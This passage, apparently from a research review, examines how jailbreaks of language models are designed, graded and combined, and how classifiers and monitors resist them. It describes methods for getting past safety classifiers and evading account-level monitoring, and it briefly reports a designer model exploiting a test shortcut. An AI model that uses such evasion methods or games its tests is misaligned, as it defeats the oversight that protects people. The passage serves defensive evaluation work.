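Replacing the program-writing agent with a simpler alternative cut the average to 68.1%, although the other agents still ran on the same capable model. Replacing any of the other agents lowered it by 5 to 11 points. A capable model's results therefore depend heavily on how the attack uses it. EvoSynth's success shows that an attacker can get the necessary capability from a model that anyone can download. But Chen, Wang and colleagues report no comparable test with a weaker model, so their results don't show that search can succeed without a capable one.

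### Recombining published methods

Where do a capable designer's improvements come from? *Claudini* (2026) gives the clearest answer, because the team recorded what each new version changed. Claude Opus 4.6 designed white-box attacks that search for text that makes the target produce a chosen output. If the chosen output consists of the tokens $t_1,\dots,t_T$, the search looks for an input $x$ that minimises the loss

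$$\mathcal L(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(t_i\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

The loss falls towards zero as the target's probability of producing that output approaches 1. It therefore shows partial progress at every step, unlike a yes-or-no judge.

Claude started with the code and results of 33 published methods. It wrote a new algorithm, ran it with a fixed amount of computation, read the result and tried again, for about 100 rounds. To separate skill at searching from tricks that suit a particular request, most of the development used random strings of tokens as the chosen output. The team repeated the experiment with three other designers. These are the average losses on Qwen2.5-7B:

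| Designer or method | Outputs used in development | New outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| A leading published method, tuned automatically | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| GLM 5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| The same published method, untuned | 3.78 | 4.02 |

GPT-5.5 also found a shortcut that scored better than its result in the table, but the team excluded it because it exploited the test without improving the search. The designers' results varied widely even though they used the same library, and GLM 5.1 did worse than automatic tuning of a single published method. Kimi K2.6, which did about as well as Claude, independently arrived at the same main idea.

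Most of the gains came from merging published methods and adjusting their settings. Claude's best algorithm was one of 46 tuned variants of a merged method. The few new ideas mainly helped the search move on when it got stuck.

To test how much the library mattered, the team gave two designers, Claude and GPT-5.5, only one basic method and internet access. Claude's best loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12 and GPT-5.5's from 1.06 to 6.03 (lower is better). Claude still beat the untuned published method, though not the tuned one. However, it wasn't working from scratch, because it had found another published method online.

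Against an open safety classifier from OpenAI, the best new algorithms from two separate runs succeeded on 75% and 80% of 40 harmful requests, while the best published method succeeded on 47.5%. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents, new algorithms developed on much smaller models succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned published method.

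That is a large advantage over the best single method on a matched budget. It doesn't establish an interaction gain, because the reported rates don't show which requests each published method broke. The advantage also didn't hold on Llama 2 7B, where Claude's best algorithm had a loss of 4.49 and the tuned version of the basic method reached 3.05.

Transfer also means something different here than for AgenticRed. The algorithm worked on the larger model, but it still needed that model's parameters to find each attack, so an ordinary customer of a closed commercial service couldn't use it.

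### Where the capability has to be

Search can replace some of an attacker's capability, but it takes more attempts. Random changes don't require a capable model, but they work only if the target sometimes complies and the provider allows thousands of queries. None of the experiments here tested a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, so they can't show that a weak attacker could make enough attempts to get past current safeguards.

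The claim that search needs capable parts holds for the attacks that Panfilov and colleagues tested and the searches that design new attacks. But the capable part doesn't have to be the model that runs the attack. AgenticRed and *Claudini* both needed a good designer, and both got much of their strength from previously published methods.

The best-supported claim is that a capable designer can build a cheap attacker. AgenticRed tested this directly, and its programs worked on models much more capable than the ones that ran them. The designer also has to do the work only once. The *Claudini* team has released its attacks, and Yuan and colleagues plan to release their best programs. Someone who copies such a program doesn't need GPT-5 or any skill in designing attacks, so the capability of an attacker's own model is a poor guide to what that attacker can do.

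## Whether a counted success is a real one

A judge can grade most responses correctly and still be wrong about most of the successes it reports. This can happen when a safeguard works well, because failed attempts then vastly outnumber real successes, and misgrading even a small share of those failures can produce more false successes than real ones.

### Rare successes

Timm and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with human labels on 600 responses. The judge counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes (false positives) and missed 23.6% of the real successes (false negatives).

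Suppose a judge with these error rates grades 100,000 responses, of which 100 are real successes. It flags about 76 of the real successes and about 2,298 of the 99,900 failures, so only 3% of the flagged responses are real. In general, if a share $\pi$ of all responses are real successes, $f$ is the false-positive rate and $m$ is the false-negative rate, the share of flagged responses that are real is

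$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m)+(1-\pi)f}.$$

| Real successes among all responses | Real successes among flagged responses |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

The same judge can therefore be reliable on a poorly protected model but nearly useless on a well-protected one. The 600 responses fit this pattern. On Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were easy to break, 188 of the 194 flagged responses were real successes. The judge flagged only two of 200 randomly chosen responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and neither was a real success.

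The example illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't estimate the accuracy of any particular search. For the two weaker models, the team chose similar numbers of flagged and unflagged responses. If flagged responses are rarer in ordinary output, the real false-positive rate is lower than 2.3% and the false-negative rate is higher than 23.6%. In the random sample from the two stronger models, the false-positive rate was 1%. Even at that rate, only about 7% of the flagged responses in the example would be real.

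### How search magnifies the errors

If a judge has a false-positive rate of 2.3% and its errors are independent, 100 failed attempts at one request have a 90% chance of producing at least one false success. False negatives matter less when there are many attempts. If three attempts at a request really succeed, the judge misses all three only about 1% of the time. A judge for repeated attempts should therefore be stricter than one for single attempts, even if it then misses more real successes.

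A guided search also builds on the judge's mistakes. If the judge counts a certain kind of empty answer as a success, the search keeps the attempt that produced it and tries variations, which are likely to produce more of the same. A false-positive rate measured on ordinary responses can therefore be far lower than the rate during the search.

The same thing happens when the judge gives scores instead of verdicts. Suppose each score $S$ is the answer's real quality $Q$ plus an error $E$, where $Q$ and $E$ are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero. The expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

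$$\mathbb E[Q\mid S=s]=\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}\,s,$$

where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_E$ are the standard deviations of quality and error. If the two are equal, half of the top answer's lead over the average is error. If a safeguard works so well that the answers hardly differ in quality, nearly all of the lead is error.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) calls the exploitation of such errors "judge-hacking". It warns that judges become less reliable on unfamiliar attacks and models, so a new attack with a higher success rate may only be better at fooling the judge. Having the judge compare two answers, as Rainbow Teaming does, doesn't solve the problem. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that attackers could manipulate both judges that compare answers and judges that assess one at a time, and that a judge's resistance depended heavily on its instructions and its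 underlying model.

### Checking a judge against people

Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled the 600 responses. They counted a response as a success only if it addressed the original request and gave specific, usable guidance. None of them was acting as a subject specialist, so they checked whether an answer was detailed enough for an expert to assess, but not whether it was correct.

The team then had reviewers relabel all 84 responses on which the judge and the first labeller had disagreed, without showing them either verdict. The reviewers sided with the judge on 18 of them, which lowered the judge's false-positive rate from 2.9% to 2.3% and its false-negative rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. Because the team rechecked only these disagreements, the second round could only make the judge look better. It could not catch responses that the judge and the first labeller might both have got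 wrong.

The judge missed 33% of the real successes in biology but only 11% in cybersecurity. The biology misses could hide universal jailbreaks. If the judge missed a third of the successes of every biology jailbreak, one that worked on all 72 requests would score only 48 on average, below FAR.AI's threshold of 54. The miss rate can't be that uniform, though, because FAR.AI did record universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3.

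A tester who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. If the judge flags a share $q$ of all responses, the estimated share of real successes is

$$\hat\pi=\frac{q-f}{1-f-m}.$$

With FAR.AI's rates, if a judge flags 3% of responses, the estimated real success rate is about 0.9%. But the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from 1.1% to 4.4%, and that uncertainty alone means the real success rate could be anywhere from zero to about 2.5%. Labelling more responses by hand would narrow this range, but sending more attempts to the target wouldn't. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) likewise separates gaps in the evidence that more data can close from those it can't.

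### When judges disagree

People also disagree about what counts as a success, so testers measure how consistently two graders apply the same labels. Simple agreement can be misleading when most responses are failures. Two graders who each flag 12% of responses at random will still agree on 79% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. If the two graders agreed on 87.6% of responses instead of 79%, their kappa would be 0.41. FAR.AI had a second person label a fifth of its sample, and the human labellers' kappa was 0.80.

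Zhang and colleagues had two automated judges grade the same 310,000 responses from 31 test conditions. One was GPT-5-mini, instructed to check whether each response completed the harmful task, and the other was WildGuard, a safety classifier. The judges agreed on 87.6% of the responses, with a median kappa of 0.41 across the conditions.

Some of the disagreements changed the results completely. In this table, the paraphrasing defence rewords each request several times and takes a majority vote on the answers:

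| Target and defence | Attack | Success per attempt, GPT-5-mini | Success per attempt, WildGuard | Requests broken in 100 attempts, GPT-5-mini | Requests broken in 100 attempts, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, paraphrasing | Random character changes | 1.9% | 18.2% | 41% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-9B, paraphrasing | Structural rewriting | 2.8% | 8.7% | 54% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, self-check (SAGE) | Structural rewriting | 1.8% | 1.2% | 22% | 12% |
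| Llama-3.1-8B, none | Structural rewriting | 50.0% | 69.5% | 95% | 99% |

Against the paraphrasing defence, which attack looks stronger depends on the judge. The structural rewriting succeeds on more requests under GPT-5-mini, but the random changes succeed on more under WildGuard. On undefended Llama, the success rates under the two judges differ by almost 20 percentage points per attempt but by only four over 100 attempts, because nearly every request succeeds at least once under either judge.

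Much of the disagreement arises because the judges measure different things. WildGuard takes in the request along with the response and may flag harmful intent that the response merely repeats, as often happens with paraphrasing. GPT-5-mini's instructions are closer to what a tester wants to know, but the human evidence for its accuracy is limited. One of the researchers labelled 100 responses, and those labels agreed with GPT-5-mini's at a kappa of 0.68. None of the 100 came from repeated attempts, the study's main subject.

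Automated grading can also overstate a safeguard's strength. The software Zhang and colleagues used counts a failed call to the judge as a safe response, so an outage can make a safeguard look strong. They checked every condition for this before reporting results.

### Comparing rates from different studies

These problems get worse when researchers compare success rates from different papers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims about which model is safer or which attack is stronger rest on measurements that aren't comparable or don't capture what the researchers intended. In the earlier comparison of five conversational attacks, for example, a smaller budget and a stricter shared judging standard changed the ranking.

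*What Counts as Attack Success* (2026) traces part of the problem to the criteria that judges apply. Harmfulness can't be observed directly, and researchers don't agree on how to judge it. Some benchmarks therefore require everyone to use the same judge. This makes results easier to compare, but every study using the benchmark then shares that judge's mistakes.

### Are jailbroken answers any use?

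One of those benchmarks, StrongREJECT (Souly et al., 2024), also addressed a different weakness in earlier tests by grading how specific and convincing an answer is, as well as whether the model refused. Many published attacks had produced answers that looked compliant but were worse than the model's answers to harmless requests. Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreak techniques lowered the model's scores on ordinary exam questions.

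If getting past a safeguard also makes the model much less capable, many of the successes counted across the field of jailbreak testing may be harmless.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, tested how much capability is lost. Checking whether an answer about a weapon is correct takes an expert, so they made models refuse questions with known answers. They used instructions or extra training to make Llama 3.1 models refuse biology or mathematics questions, then attacked them with eight kinds of jailbreak. They defined the jailbreak tax as

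$$\frac{A_0-A_J}{A_0},$$

where $A_0$ is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and $A_J$ is its accuracy on the questions it answers after a jailbreak.

The loss of accuracy varied enormously. When PAIR got the 70-billion-parameter model to answer school mathematics problems, the model's accuracy fell from 94% to about 8%, a relative loss of 91%. Retraining the model to undo its refusals reduced accuracy only slightly, so the loss came from the attack rather than the safety measure. There was no clear relationship between how often an attack got an answer and how much it reduced accuracy.

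The team also tested refusals that a developer had trained into a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They reworded mathematics problems to mention dangerous subjects, which made the model refuse most of them. To rule out odd wording as the cause of wrong answers, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly in an equally odd but harmless version. PAIR and TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. Both methods search for wording that gets an answer, without checking whether the answer is right.

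Larger Llama models didn't lose less accuracy than smaller ones when jailbroken. But Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that newer models lost clearly less. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red teamers who had attacked real safeguards. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking the model to reason and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

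The average relative loss fell from 33.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, to 7.7% on Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning effort. These are the accuracies without a jailbreak and on average across the jailbreaks:

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6% → 39.1% | 92.4% → 87.3% |
| Biosecurity knowledge | 82.2% → 55.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
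| Virology troubleshooting | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| DNA cloning | 57.6% → 39.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |

About two-thirds of Opus's average loss came from the cloning test, which involves long, multi-step problems. Even on that test, jailbroken Opus outperformed an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, running without a jailbreak. An attacker cares more about how good the answers are than about how much the jailbreak worsened them.

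The two studies probably disagree about model size because they used different attacks. Most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested disguise the text with an encoding, which weaker models often failed to decode. More capable models can decode it, but they can't recover information lost when a question is rewritten, which may be why size didn't help with PAIR.

A stronger attack doesn't have to reduce accuracy either. Boundary Point Jailbreaking uses an automated search to find text that misleads a classifier while leaving the question unchanged. Across the three models that Anthropic protects with its classifiers, 92% to 100% of test queries using this method got past the classifiers, and accuracy fell by less than 5%.

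Zhu and colleagues all work at Anthropic and tested only its models, and most of their jailbreaks don't get past its current classifiers. They also found a much larger loss of ability when an AI agent carried out long biology tasks. On a version of Opus 4.6 trained not to refuse, nine jailbreaks reduced the average score by 40%. The team calls this result preliminary because the agent often dropped the disguise partway through, and a better attack might preserve more of the agent's ability.

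The objection still partly holds for small models and long agent tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B behind SAGE, only 12% of the answers that Zhang and colleagues counted as successes contained specifics that someone could act on. But in question answering, the tax on the most capable model in the Claude study is already too small to serve as a safeguard. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on it when arguing that a model is safe.

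### What a claim about harm requires

A success rate can support a claim about harm only if the final grade comes from a judge that didn't guide the search. In the opening example, 3% of flagged responses were real. If a second judge had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, about 52% of the responses both judges flagged would be real. A second judge that makes the same mistakes as the first would add nothing, so the second judge should use a different model and different instructions.

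People also need to check successes that the search selected, because the judge's error rate on ordinary responses may not apply to them. If reviewers examine 50 randomly chosen successes and find that all are real, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of the full set are false. A developer who wants to show that a safeguard works should also have people check responses the judge didn't flag, because missed successes make the safeguard look stronger than it is.

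Testers also need to measure how useful the answers are, preferably by comparing them with answers from the same model without safeguards, on tasks with checkable results. Suppose one attack gets answers to 90% of questions but only 10% of those answers are correct, while another gets answers to 20% of questions and 90% of them are correct. The first attack has the higher success rate but produces only 9 correct answers per 100 questions, while the second produces 18.

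## The argument against testing attackers one at a time

Suppose a developer runs ten attackers against a model separately and all ten fail. The argument that this doesn't prove the safeguard works has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The test shows that each listed attacker fails alone.
2. A real adversary can combine those attackers, or parts of them, cheaply.
3. A combination can succeed where each of its parts fails.
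4. The separate results set no upper limit on how often a combination succeeds.
5. So the test doesn't show that the safeguard will hold against a real adversary.

Failed attempts also do not prove that an attacker can never succeed alone. If an attacker makes $n$ independent attempts and all fail, a tester can be 95% confident only that its success rate per attempt is below about $3/n$, or 1% after 300 failures.

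Combining attackers is easy once someone has built the tools. Designing a good attack program may take a capable model, but anyone can copy the finished program.

The experiments on combinations support the third premise, though they also show that many combinations fail. Some pairs of models that shared a programming task succeeded far more often than separate attempts could explain, but most chains of two text transformations did worse than the better transformation did alone. A single success proves that combinations can work, but a developer can't infer from it how often they will.

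Whether the fourth premise is true depends on how the adversary uses the attackers. If the adversary only pools them, running each separately and keeping every success, ten scores of zero mean that the pool breaks nothing on the same budgets. If the adversary composes them, it could still break anywhere from none to all of the requests, given the same ten scores.

### The precedent from image classifiers

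Researchers who defend image classifiers have long had trouble with weak tests. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Researchers usually measure a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test images the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

Most papers measured adversarial robustness with a single attack or weaker versions of it, according to Croce and Hein (2020) in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their alternative, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the classifier as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two follow the classifier's gradients, a third (FAB) looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth (Square Attack) makes random changes without using gradients.

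Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that behave the same way every time. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. These four models show how much the attacks could disagree:

| Model | Published robust accuracy | First gradient attack | Second gradient attack | FAB | Square Attack | All four together |
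|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62.5% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% |
| B | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| C | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| D | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |

A tester who used only the first gradient attack would have concluded that model D was very robust, even though two of the other attacks broke it on every image.

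However, the four attacks together did little better than the best single attack on each model. On the 46 models in the paper's main table, the largest difference was about 2.2 percentage points. Nearly all the benefit came from having at least one attack that suited the model, and none of the attacks built on another's results.

AutoAttack is therefore good evidence against relying on one attacker, but weaker evidence against testing several attackers separately, because anyone who saw the four separate results for model D would already know it was broken.

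Croce and Hein present AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, as a minimum test for new defences. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a later leaderboard of more than 120 defences. The leaderboard shows each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack beside its best known accuracy figure, so its users don't treat AutoAttack as the strongest possible test.

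Pooled results from separate attacks have also understated how often attackers can succeed against language models. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) compared six automated attacks with people who could hold a conversation with the target. Against four defences, the people's success rate was 19 to 65 percentage points higher than the pooled rate for the automated attacks.

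### Attacks tuned to the defence

AutoAttack uses the same settings for every defence, whereas Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences for language models. Most of these defences are meant to stop agent hijacking, and the rest jailbreaks. Some had looked nearly perfect because attacks from fixed lists succeeded against them only 1% or 2% of the time.

| How the defence works | Number tested | Success rate of the adapted attacks |
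|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | 3 | Over 95% on all three |
| Trains the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Puts a separate filter around the model | 4 | Over 90% on three, 71% on the other |
| Runs a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 2 | 95% on one, every case on the other |

The team used four families of attack: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human red teaming. They checked the successful attacks by hand, so mistakes by an automated judge are unlikely to explain the results.

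The team didn't measure what several attack families could do together, so the study gives more direct evidence that adaptation and effort strengthen attacks than that combination does. The evolutionary search does combine components, because a language model mutates the attempts and a score determines which survive. But the team didn't test those parts alone, so the study doesn't show that the search succeeded because of their interaction.

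Against one of the hidden-check defences, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of how the defence worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge. As a rough estimate, then, most of its success on this defence didn't depend on that knowledge.

More than 500 people also took part in a red-teaming competition. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. The 100% figure combines the work of many people, so a typical participant would have done worse.

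These results also show that combining attackers won't fix a test if all of them are weak. A developer could try hundreds of combinations of old, fixed attacks and still miss what one well-tuned search would find.

### Attempts that the provider can see

A developer could object that many of these attackers had advantages that customers lack. When Nasr and colleagues attacked filters, for example, their search had access to each filter's confidence score. Customers usually can't see these scores, and a provider may close their accounts after repeated suspicious requests.

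Hiding a classifier's scores from attackers isn't enough to protect it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack that got past classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The only feedback it used was whether each attempt was flagged. But it took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's, on accounts exempt from bans. The institute says repeated flags would probably have got ordinary accounts banned.

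Providers can detect large-scale misuse, but attackers can obtain many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 700 each. The companies were collecting training data rather than searching for jailbreaks, so their requests may have been harder to recognise as misuse.

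A provider can look for similar attempts across accounts instead. An ordinary classifier $C$ judges each query $x_t$ by itself. A stateful classifier $C_s$ also uses a record $S_{t-1}$ of earlier queries, which it updates each time:

$$C(x_t)\in\{0,1\},\qquad C_s(x_t,S_{t-1})\in\{0,1\},\qquad S_t=U(S_{t-1},x_t).$$

Here 1 means "block" and $U$ is the rule for updating the record. An automated search usually sends many versions of the same request, which look much more suspicious as a group than separately.

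*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that groups queries by meaning and has a second model review each group. On 35 harmful requests, the defence cut the success rate of Boundary Point Jailbreaking from 77% to zero and of PAIR from 80% to 9%. But attacks tailored to the defence succeeded on up to 100% of the requests.

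Those figures count requests that got past the classifiers, whether or not a model would have given a useful answer. The defence also blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, ten times as many as the ordinary classifier did. Sabolić and colleagues built it from general-purpose models, so a version trained for the task might stop more attacks and block fewer harmless queries.

The results resemble the history of image classifiers, which the same paper recounts. In 2019, researchers proposed flagging users who sent an image too similar to their earlier ones. A later system compared images across all users. In 2023, an adaptive attack defeated such defences.

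Monitoring across accounts can still catch more attackers, and catch them sooner. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, hid split cyberattacks in simulated traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
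|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

The monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier than the standard one. It also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, though Brown and colleagues hadn't designed it to. Six red teamers attacked it for two months and tended to reuse variants of the same attack, even after switching accounts.

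Harmful conversations are probably much rarer than one in 100 on a real service, and the paper reports that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. Refusing 1.5% of harmless conversations would also be a drawback, because a service with a million of them a day would refuse about 15,000.

Detection has a more basic limit when the attacker splits a task into harmless-looking requests. Sun and colleagues tested ten detection policies on attackers who could retry and use accounts that the provider couldn't link. The policies were allowed to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same kinds of help and 0.5% of unrelated requests. All ten either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded those limits. On types of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt.

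The objection therefore applies most strongly to searches that send thousands of similar, openly harmful attempts. For these searches, a test on exempt accounts overstates the risk from an ordinary customer. The objection is much weaker for an attacker who develops the attack on another model first, needs only a few attempts, or sends requests that look harmless. A test can include account monitoring, but then it should also include attackers who know about the monitoring.

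### Defences can combine too

Defenders can combine imperfect safeguards just as attackers can combine weak components, but the benefit depends on how often the safeguards fail on the same attempts. If two safeguards each miss 1% of attempts, both will miss only 0.01% if their failures are independent, but up to 1% if they aren't.

Two layers that fail independently on an average set of attempts can still fail together against a guided search, which keeps attempts that make progress and can end up concentrating on the few that both layers miss. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks continued to work when several filters were combined.

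The two layers must also check the same attempts. In a cascade, such as Astra's two tiers of classifiers, an attempt that the first classifier misses never reaches the second. If the first misses a share $m_1$ and the second clears a share $m_2$ of the harmful attempts it receives, the cascade misses

$$m_1+(1-m_1)m_2.$$

When each stage misses 1% of the attacks that reach it, the cascade misses almost 2%. The cascade saves computing power, but its first stage must flag far more than the system finally blocks.

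Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers provide the most detailed public evidence on layered safeguards. A language model writes the classifiers' training examples from a constitution, a list of rules about what is and isn't allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original system, which had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output.

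To see what each layer contributed, the team replayed a sample of prompts from human red teamers. A model without safety training gave harmful help on about 16% of them. Refusal training lowered this to 14%, adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding an output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. The figures don't include the output classifier without the input classifier, so they can't show whether the two classifiers failed independently.

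The red teaming behind those prompts shows that pooling jailbreaks can change a result. The company invited 405 people to find a single jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten harmful questions. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody submitted one that answered all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Sharma and colleagues recognised that a person could use several jailbreaks, so they also pooled each participant's reports. Under a stricter standard, which required close to the full detail of an unguarded model, the best single report answered five questions and the best participant's pooled reports answered six.

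The team pooled each participant's reports, but did not pool reports across participants. At the half-detail standard, even the hardest question was answered in four reports, so pooling everyone's reports would have covered all ten questions, although no single report did. This result overstates the danger, because the team believes many of the high-scoring answers exploited the grading and were much less useful than an unguarded model's answers. Even so, whether the safeguard held depends partly on whether attackers share what they find.

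This early system also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would be unacceptable in a public product. A later version, trained to block chemical weapons information, increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

Further testing found that the input and output classifiers had a weakness in common. Each saw only half of the exchange, and some attacks produced text that looked harmless without the other half. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced them with a classifier that reads the input and output together. They then developed cheaper systems with two stages. In this table, a serious jailbreak is one that answered more than five of eight harmful questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

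| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Red-teaming queries | Jailbreaks per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The probe in the last system is a simple program that reads the protected model's activations. On past jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. Layers that use different information therefore seem to share fewer weaknesses, though Cunningham and colleagues found only that the layers' errors were more independent, not fully independent.

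In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refuses only 0.05%. Sending on far more traffic than the system refuses reduces the risk that the first stage will miss a harmful exchange.

The improvement in the table is less certain than it looks. With only one serious jailbreak in 198,000 queries, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000 queries, which includes the original system's rate. The team also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

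Layers can fail together for reasons unrelated to their training. During the original red teaming, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The error made one report look like a universal jailbreak. A test of the classifiers alone would have missed it, so a developer who relies on several layers needs to test the whole system as customers use it.

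### What a finite test can establish

No developer can test every combination. Twelve transformations can form 132 ordered pairs, 1,320 ordered triples and 11,880 chains of four. Testing every triple with 100 attempts at each of 100 requests would take 13.2 million queries, even with only one generator and one target.

If a test had to cover every possible attacker to be useful, no test would be useful, including tests of combinations. The argument's conclusion is therefore right only if "hold" means resisting every attacker who might try. Separate tests still provide some evidence about the attackers that a developer tested.

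A confirmed success is easier to interpret than a failure, because one working jailbreak proves that a safeguard has a weakness. A failed attack is only evidence that the safeguard holds, and the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the attackers tried. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

Participants in the bounty programme for Anthropic's two-classifier cascade found no jailbreak that answered all the target questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model. Expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort. The bounty result was accurate for the people who took part, but it didn't predict what attackers with more skill and better tools could do.

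Testers can also choose which combinations to try instead of trying them all. An attack that every layer stops and one that only the last layer stops both have an overall success rate of zero. Testers can tell them apart by running every attempt through every layer, even after one layer has blocked it. An attack that often gets past the filter and another that often overcomes the model's refusals are a promising pair, even if neither has succeeded alone. If no attack gets past one of the layers, combinations of the same attacks are less likely to work, though a combination might still have an effect that none of its parts had.

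An automated search can then look for combinations within a fixed budget, while testers spend the same budget on the components separately. If no attack succeeds, the result would support a claim such as "neither these attackers nor the combinations this search tried got any of 100 requests past the safeguards within 1,000 attempts at each". That claim doesn't cover attackers with other tools or more attempts, but other testers can check it and try to disprove it.

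## Measuring a safeguard by the cost of breaking it

To show how hard a safeguard is to break, testers can describe an adversary's resources, such as a set of techniques and a budget, and estimate what a successful attack would cost. A list of failed attackers doesn't show this. If the adversary may combine techniques, the estimate covers combinations from the start.

FAR.AI took this approach in the July 2026 test behind its leaderboard. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them.

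### Sampling from 100 million combinations

Every attack in the test contains one of 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request and can also run alone. The software can add any of 21 supporting techniques, one of 17 transformations and one of six fixed follow-up messages. More than 100 million combinations are valid.

FAR.AI tested 1,500 combinations of attack components. The software chose 1,000 at random, and one experienced red teamer put together the other 500. Both sets used the core strategies about equally often, so the red teamer couldn't concentrate on a favourite.

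The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks, with 72 requests in each of these five domains. Sending all 360 requests with every combination would have taken 540,000 queries per model, so the team dropped unpromising combinations early:

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 (50%) |
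| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

Each combination passed or failed separately for each model and domain. The first stage took 60,000 queries per model. It should have rejected few good combinations, since one that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing. A combination that passed all three stages in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak.

| Target | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Average cost of finding one at random | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
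|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
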